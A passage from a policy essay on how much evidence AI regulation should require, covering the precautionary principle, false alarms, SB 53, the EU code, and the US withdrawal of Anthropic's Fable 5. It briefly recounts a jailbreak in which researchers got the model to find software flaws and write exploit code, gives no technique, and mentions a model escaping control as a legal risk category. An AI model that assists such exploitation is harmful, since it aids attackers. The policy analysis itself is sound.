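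Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, tries to defend the principle against this objection. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Steel combines three ideas. First, people should avoid decision rules that scientific uncertainty can paralyse. Second, anyone applying the principle must specify how much people need to know about a danger, how bad the harm would have to be, and what precaution they should then take. Third, the precaution must be proportionate to the harm. For Steel, proportionality includes consistency, which means that the standard of evidence that justifies a precaution must not also count against it.

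A government might decide that a plausible route to catastrophe is enough to justify banning new AI models. But if the ban could also plausibly lead to catastrophe, perhaps by letting a hostile state take the lead in AI, the same standard counts against the ban. The government would then have to require more evidence for both risks or choose a milder precaution. A testing requirement meets this standard more easily, because it is hard to describe a plausible way for one to cause a catastrophe.

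Steel's first idea counts against demanding proof of harm, and the third counts against demanding proof of safety. The standard that remains is close to the decision rule but is stated in words instead of numbers. That is an advantage when nobody can defend the numbers, but people can disagree about what is proportionate as much as they disagree about p.

### Late warnings and false alarms

Past warnings might show whether people more often respond too slowly to real hazards or act on false alarms. The European Environment Agency collected 14 cases in *Late lessons from early warnings* in 2001 and 20 more in 2013. Most involve hazards that governments were slow to act on. The cases include BSE and asbestos. Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported in 1898 that asbestos dust was harming workers' health, but Britain didn't ban the last type of asbestos until 1999.

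The collection shows that early warnings often existed and that ignoring them could be very expensive. It does not show how often early warnings are right, because the agency mostly chose hazards that had turned out to be real. Suppose scientists issued 1,000 warnings in a century and 50 were correct, all of them ignored. Every case in a report on those 50 would include a correct warning that was ignored, even though 95% of the 1,000 warnings were wrong.

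The editors of the first volume knew about this problem and looked for false alarms. People suggested candidates, including the Year 2000 problem, but the editors thought none was solid enough to include. For the second volume, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 cases that critics of regulation had called false alarms. They accepted only four as cases of a government acting against a danger that did not exist. In many of the others, the risk was real, scientists had not settled the question, or no government had acted.

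One of the four was the American campaign against swine flu in 1976. The government vaccinated more than 40 million people against a pandemic that never came, and the vaccine gave roughly one in 100,000 of them Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. Another was saccharin, a sweetener that gave rats bladder cancer. It carried a warning label in the United States for more than 20 years, until scientists concluded that the effect did not apply to people.

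Hansen and Tickner's result is a good reason to distrust lists of supposed false alarms, but four in 88 doesn't measure how often precautions are unnecessary. The 88 were cases critics had chosen to write about, and a ban that quietly ended a harmless product might never have attracted a critic. It is also hard to prove that a ban was unnecessary, because people stop using the product and researchers have little reason to keep studying it. If an unnecessary ban has a one in ten chance of being exposed, four proven cases suggest about 40 in total.

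The argument that false alarms in regulation are rare because hardly anyone has proved one has the same form as the argument that AI is safe because no one has measured harm from it. Advocates of precaution who reject the argument about AI should also reject the one about false alarms.

The record may be more useful as a guide to when to act. In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, predicted that gases used in spray cans and refrigerators would damage the ozone layer. In 1978 the United States took a fairly cheap step on the strength of that prediction, banning most spray cans that used the gases before anyone had reliably measured any damage. British scientists reported the hole in the ozone layer in 1985, and two years later governments agreed to the more expensive step of limiting the gases worldwide. Casper and colleagues quote the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway,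 who note that the prediction led people to check for damage.

### The comparison with tobacco

Casper and colleagues compare today's calls for more evidence on AI with the tobacco industry's campaign against regulation. They print three quotations with the topics removed and invite readers to guess which is about AI. One is from a cancer doctor who told Congress in 1965 that it should not act on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence". Another is from a 1990 paper against action on climate change, and the third is from the letter that Lofgren and other members of Congress sent to Newsom about SB 1047.

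The similarity between the quotations is weak evidence that the AI sceptics are wrong. Someone who opposed the warning label on saccharin could have used the same words and been right. Whether such a statement was reasonable depends on how much evidence there was at the time.

The doctor who asked Congress in 1965 to wait for positive evidence about smoking already had a great deal of it. Researchers in Britain and the United States had linked smoking to lung cancer in 1950, and other teams had since followed large groups of smokers and non-smokers for years. The US Surgeon General's report of 1964 drew on more than 7,000 articles and concluded that the average male smoker was nine to ten times as likely to get lung cancer as a non-smoker, and that heavy smokers were at least 20 times as likely.

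No evidence comparable to what the tobacco companies denied exists for AI and biological weapons. People who call the laboratory evidence inconclusive are right. The tobacco companies' dishonesty in denying evidence should not be held against people who point out that there is little evidence.

The comparison is closer for some other AI harms. Rishi Bommasani and 19 co-authors, writing in *Science* in July 2025, drew on an international scientific report to list scams, nonconsensual sexual images, child sexual abuse material, biased systems and privacy violations among the harms that AI already causes. The inclusion of biased systems conflicts with Helberg's dismissal of AI discrimination.

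The comparison with tobacco is also fair where companies hold most of the evidence. Casper and colleagues quote S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco who helped run its campaign and later regretted it. Green called a demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay". This fairly describes a company that asks for proof while keeping the relevant data to itself, but "always" is too strong, since a demand for proof can also lead someone to run a trial. Unlike the tobacco companies, the leading AI companies publish some alarming findings about their own products, although they decide which ones.

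### Three positions on AI policy

In *Science*, Bommasani and his co-authors call for policy that is based on evidence and also produces more of it. They recommend that governments encourage testing before release, require large AI companies to disclose more about their safety practices, monitor harm after release, and protect outside researchers who test models in good faith. They also warn that tobacco and fossil fuel companies used uncertainty to delay action. Casper and colleagues had complained that an earlier article by Bommasani and others offered only vague milestones. The *Science* article is more specific on policy and also lists authors' ties to industry.

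Their most useful suggestion may be "if-then" rules, in which people agree in advance what to do if certain evidence appears. A sceptic who thinks AI will never help beginners make weapons should be willing to accept strict rules that take effect only if a trial shows it does. The two sides would still have to agree on what trial result would count as showing this. With a threshold as strict as Amazon's double requirement, a real danger could easily fail to trigger the rule.

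Narayanan and Kapoor emphasize resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. Companies that sell synthetic DNA can screen orders, and software makers can pay people to report flaws. Such measures help whether or not an attacker uses AI, so a government does not need to know how much AI adds to the risk before paying for them. In the decision rule, p then covers attacks of every kind, which makes it much easier to estimate than if it covered only attacks that depend on AI.

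They are more wary of restrictions on what AI companies may release. In their 2026 essay, they ask for a stronger justification when a measure restricts people before any harm has been demonstrated, burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses the normal lawmaking process. A ban on open-weight models would do at least the first two. They also think restricting releases would gain only a few months, because other developers soon catch up. But they accept that precaution is sometimes warranted, and that giving defenders early access to a new model could help.

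A few months' delay can help a lot if defenders use the time well, but whether they will is uncertain, and this is also the main doubt about resilience. The backlog of unfixed flaws from Project Glasswing is not encouraging, and Kapoor and Narayanan themselves describe governments' efforts at resilience so far as "underwhelming". If society strengthens its defences more slowly than AI improves, delaying a model's release may be the only protection available for a while.

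Casper and colleagues distinguish process regulation, which requires testing, documentation or reporting, from substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems. In food law, requiring a nutrition label is process regulation, while banning an ingredient is substantive. They accept that thin evidence can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules, because governments get the evidence through them. They list 15 process measures, including registration of frontier models, outside risk assessments and whistleblower protection.

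In the example of the government that waits a year for a trial, raising the trial's chance of finding a danger from 30% to 80% increased the value of waiting from $4.6 billion to about $12 billion. A reporting rule that improved the evidence that much would be worth over $7 billion, even if it never directly prevented any harm.

Voluntary reporting may not be enough, because lawyers often advise companies not to put dangers in writing, in case an opponent uses the documents in court. A careful company that records what it finds may be worse off than one that avoids looking. Requiring every company to do the same tests and keep the same records mostly removes that disadvantage.

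Their weakest claim is that the risk of burdening the wrong companies with paperwork is "practically negligible", which they do not support with an estimate. One registration form is a small burden, but 15 kinds of requirement in dozens of states may not be, especially for a small company. Required reports also provide no evidence if nobody reads or checks them. Advocates of process rules should say what they expect to learn from each rule, and drop those they learn nothing from.

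### What they agree on

These positions have a lot in common. All three groups support more openness about how companies test their models, reports of harmful incidents, and legal protection for outside researchers. Narayanan co-wrote both the *Science* article and, with Kapoor, *AI as Normal Technology*, which calls for "evidence-seeking policies".

The agreement extends to people with very different expectations. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Asterisk, 2025) with the team behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI transforms the world within a few years. They agreed that developers of frontier models should have to disclose their safety measures, that independent auditors should test the models during and after training, and that governments need more technical expertise. They also agreed that nobody should put current AI systems in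 control of nuclear weapons or other critical systems.

The remaining dispute is mostly about substantive rules, such as licences for new models or limits on open-weight releases. These rules can be expensive and hard to reverse, so the probability of harm matters much more, and the estimates of that probability differ by a factor of 250. The lack of measured harm gives opponents of process rules little support, because even the scholars most doubtful about catastrophic risk want governments to collect the missing evidence.

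## What evidence do existing rules and company policies require?

Long before frontier models existed, regulators had to decide how much evidence of safety to require. Some set a numerical threshold, as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did for diabetes drugs in 2008.

### A numerical limit on heart risk

*FDA Revamps Safety Testing for new Type 2 Diabetes Drugs* (Mezher, 2020) traces the FDA's rule to a 2007 analysis suggesting that Avandia, a widely used diabetes drug, might raise the risk of heart attacks. Some safety advocates wanted companies to complete large trials of heart outcomes before the FDA approved any new diabetes drug. Others thought the FDA should approve a drug that controlled blood sugar as long as no warning signs had appeared, which treats the absence of measured harm as evidence of safety. BioCentury's *Diabetes safety test* (2008) called the FDA's rule "a middle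 path".

The rule set limits on the risk ratio for heart attacks and similar events, comparing people who took the drug with people who did not. Before approval, a company had to show that the upper end of the 95% confidence interval was below 1.8. After approval, the limit was 1.3. In 2018, the FDA asked its advisers whether both limits were still useful.

A null result from a small trial would not have been enough. If a trial has two equal groups and half of the heart attacks happen in each, the drug seems to make no difference. But with only 30 heart attacks in total, the interval ends at about 2.05 and the drug fails. With 100, it ends at about 1.48, which is low enough for approval but not for the later limit. With 500, it ends at about 1.19 and the drug meets both limits.

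The Active Site trial of AI in biology had an interval ending at 2.62, so it would not have met either limit. The comparison is only an illustration, because the FDA chose its limits for heart attacks, not laboratory tasks. Still, a diabetes drug with that result would have stayed off the market, and companies were already selling the models in the trial.

The FDA withdrew the limits in March 2020, after many large trials. The FDA's *Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* (2020), a draft replacement, reports that none of the trials found a higher risk of heart problems caused by blocked blood flow, and that some drugs lowered it.

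The absence of measured harm was good evidence of safety here, because companies had designed the trials to detect the harm. But the trials could not show what would have happened without the rule. A company with worrying early results had a reason to drop its drug, so the rule may have kept some dangerous drugs from reaching a large trial.

The FDA also continues to ask for evidence. Its draft guidance recommends testing a new drug on at least 1,500 patients for a year and 500 for two years, including 600 with heart disease. If none of the 1,500 has a particular side effect, the rule of three excludes a yearly rate above about 1 in 500. The FDA can still ask a company to rule out a particular level of risk when early data raise a concern.

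Most rules for AI have no such number. They also differ in who has to supply the evidence and what happens when it is unclear.

| Rule | What triggers action | Who supplies the evidence | If the evidence is unclear |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FDA limits, 2008 to 2020 | A company applies to sell a diabetes drug | The company | No approval |
| California's SB 53 | A developer releases a frontier model | The developer | The developer follows its own published policy |
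| EU code of practice | A developer plans to market a very capable model | The developer | The developer takes precautions and judges whether the risk is acceptable |
| US policy on open-weight models, 2024 | The added risks substantially outweigh the added benefits | The government | No restrictions, but more monitoring |
| US export controls on Anthropic's models, June 2026 | Officials learn of a way around a model's safeguards | The government, in private | Access stops first |
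| Anthropic's policy on weapons safeguards | Tests cannot rule out a dangerous ability | The developer | The developer adds safeguards |

### California's SB 53

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. Wilson Sonsini's *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025) calls it a "pared-back successor". Most of it took effect on 1 January 2026. Newsom had criticised SB 1047 for selecting models by computing power and cost. SB 53 also uses computing power, covering models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but its requirements for developers are much lighter.

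*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a law archived by AGORA, requires developers with yearly revenue above $500 million to publish and follow a policy for managing catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must summarise their risk assessments, the results and the role of any outside testers. Every three months or so, they must also send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally.

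None of these duties depends on anyone having measured harm. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only cases where the model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a serious crime without human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control.

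The law does not specify how likely such an event must be before a developer has to act. Each company sets its own thresholds, and its policy determines what happens after an inconclusive test. A company may also weaken its policy if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. But it may not mislead the public about whether it is following the policy, and the state can impose civil penalties for violations.

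SB 53 also includes a version of marginal risk. It does not count the risk from information that people could get in similar form from a source other than a general-purpose AI model. If other AI models counted as sources, a developer could excuse each new model by pointing to the previous one. If each of five generations made an attacker 20% more likely to succeed than the one before, no single step would look alarming, but together they would make success about 2.5 times as likely.

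### The European code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce large-scale ("systemic") risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The European Commission describes its code of practice, published in July 2025, as a voluntary way to show compliance.

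The code appears in full in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Developers who sign it agree to assess each model before putting it on the market. If they find a risk unacceptable, they must add safeguards and assess the model again. They must also estimate when they will have a model that crosses the next risk level. The estimate should give them time to build safeguards before a test shows they are needed, as Righetti recommended after the Active Site trial.

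The code invokes the precautionary principle for risks where the "lack or quality of scientific data" prevents a complete assessment. Under the code, developers should also use the best available methods unless a simpler one can "conclusively" rule out a risk. METR (2025) drafted a model company policy based partly on the code, which calls for safety margins and strong elicitation.

These requirements put the burden of proof on the developer, who also sets the standard. Under a commitment that the Future of Life Institute reproduces, signatories write their own criteria for acceptable risk and use them to decide whether to proceed. Two companies could therefore get the same test result and reach opposite decisions without either breaking the commitment. The FDA, by contrast, applied the same limit of 1.8 to every drug company.

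The duty to report incidents also has a gap. Herbosch points out that the Act defines a serious incident only for AI systems, meaning models set up for a particular use, not for the general-purpose models themselves.

### Monitoring open-weight models

The US government put the burden of proof on itself in 2024, when it considered restricting the release of open-weight models. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, concluded in its *Recommendations* that there was not enough evidence of marginal risk to justify restrictions, nor enough evidence to say that restrictions would never be appropriate.

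The agency proposed that the government keep a list of possible harms, including unlikely ones. For each, officials would choose warning signs, a threshold and possible responses in advance. This approach avoids the common mistake of treating thin evidence as evidence of safety. Officials would also watch the best closed models, since open-weight models tend to gain the same abilities later. The agency called this delay the "policymaking runway".

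The NTIA left the models unrestricted in the meantime because restrictions would burden developers and would prevent researchers from studying the models and gathering the missing evidence. The second reason is weaker for a very dangerous model, because nobody can recall it once the research is done. The NTIA acknowledged that evidence to justify restrictions might arise only after models with the dangerous abilities existed.

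The plan also required monitoring, and the agency wrote that the government lacked the capacity to monitor many of the risks. In January 2025 President Trump rescinded an order requiring frontier developers to share safety test results with the government (Loesel, 2026, *Washington Doesn’t Need Beijing’s AI Playbook*). Companies could still share results voluntarily, but the government had lost a source of evidence that its plan to wait depended on.

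### The June 2026 order

On 2 June 2026, two months after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an order on AI and cybersecurity. The order directs officials to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered". Under a voluntary framework, developers can give the government access to these models up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The order does not authorise mandatory licensing.

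The trigger here is a measured ability, so officials do not have to wait for an attack before acting. But the test is classified, so outsiders cannot tell how capable a model has to be to meet the trigger or how the government handles a borderline result. Conner (2026) found in *The Many Open Questions* that the framework was still unpublished in mid-October.

Critics attacked the order from both sides. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, thought it had the parts of a workable system but was too weak because it was voluntary. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called it no longer voluntary and, in practice, a licensing system. Loesel had opposed government review of models before release in May, when officials were still considering it.

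### The withdrawal of Fable 5

On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department went much further and barred all foreign nationals, even those inside the United States, from using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June and Mythos 5, a less restricted version, to selected organisations. It could not reliably check users' nationality immediately, so it shut both models off for everyone.

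The US government published almost no evidence for its directive to suspend access to Fable 5. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026) noted that the government had not disclosed the order, its reasons or its legal basis. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the government's letter gave no specific details, and that officials had described a possible "jailbreak", a way around the model's safeguards, only verbally.

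Most of what the public knows comes from Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic gave the same tasks to older and weaker models. Several found the same flaws, and all those tested could write the exploit code.

Anthropic's defence was therefore about marginal risk, the idea Casado had used against regulation. Anthropic also complained that the government's standard would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if officials applied it to every company. In Tech Policy Press' *Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos Export Ban*, Alex Stamos agreed that many public models could do the same things.

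It is reasonable to compare Fable 5 with other chatbots when deciding whether to withdraw it, because withdrawing one model prevents very little if attackers can get the same help from a dozen others. SB 53 rules out a similar comparison. A law that covers every frontier model can reduce the help that all of them provide, so it makes more sense to compare them with tools that do not use AI.

Anthropic wrote that nobody had found a technique that unlocked a broad range of hacking abilities, despite thousands of hours of testing, but it expected that someone eventually would. The company had an obvious interest in minimising the problem, and a narrow bypass is still some evidence that a wider one may exist.

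The department lifted the controls on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases, but also blocked harmless requests more often. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited an evaluation of "diversion risks", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026). The phrase refers to technology reaching the wrong hands, but leaves unclear what had changed.

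OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 that same week, at the government's request, and got approval for a wide release in July. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) accepts that the government may sometimes need to restrict a model, and that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. It calls on Congress to require disclosure and judicial review.

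Disclosure would help sceptics as much as advocates of precaution. Without it, nobody outside the government can check whether officials stopped a serious danger, overreacted to a minor flaw or, as Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggested, punished a company that had quarrelled with the administration.

Anthropic and several other companies have since begun drafting a scale for judging jailbreaks. It would score a technique on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill it requires, and how easy it is to find. If the government and the companies had agreed on such a scale before June, they could have argued about where Amazon's technique belonged on it.

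### If-then commitments

Many company policies are if-then commitments. If a test shows that a model has a certain dangerous ability, the company must have certain safeguards in place before it releases the model or continues developing it. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (November 2025) listed safety policies from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, but none from the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud.

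These commitments do not require anyone to predict when a danger will arrive, so people with very different expectations can agree to them. The difficulty is deciding what to do when a test is inconclusive. A company can add safeguards only when a test shows danger, or it can add them unless a test rules danger out, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. A hypothetical example with 100 models illustrates both choices.

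| | Test shows danger | Test is unclear | Test rules out danger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 dangerous models | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| 90 harmless models | 2 | 38 | 50 |

A company that adds safeguards only after proof of danger covers four of the ten dangerous models and two harmless ones. If it instead keeps safeguards in place until a model is proven safe, it covers nine dangerous models and 40 harmless ones. The stricter policy protects against five more dangerous models but adds unnecessary safeguards to 38 more harmless ones, so it is worthwhile if missing a dangerous model is at least 7.6 times as bad as adding safeguards to a harmless one.

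As models become too capable for existing tests to assess, more of them fall into the middle column. This makes the strict policy more burdensome and the lenient one more dangerous, so better tests would help under either policy.

A commitment also has to be kept when it becomes inconvenient. Anthropic had promised to pause if it could not make its models safe enough, but it removed that unilateral commitment in February 2026. A reasonable argument for the change is that one company's pause achieves little if its competitors carry on. But Anthropic already had competitors when it made the promise, and outsiders who had relied on it as a safeguard were left with less protection than they expected.
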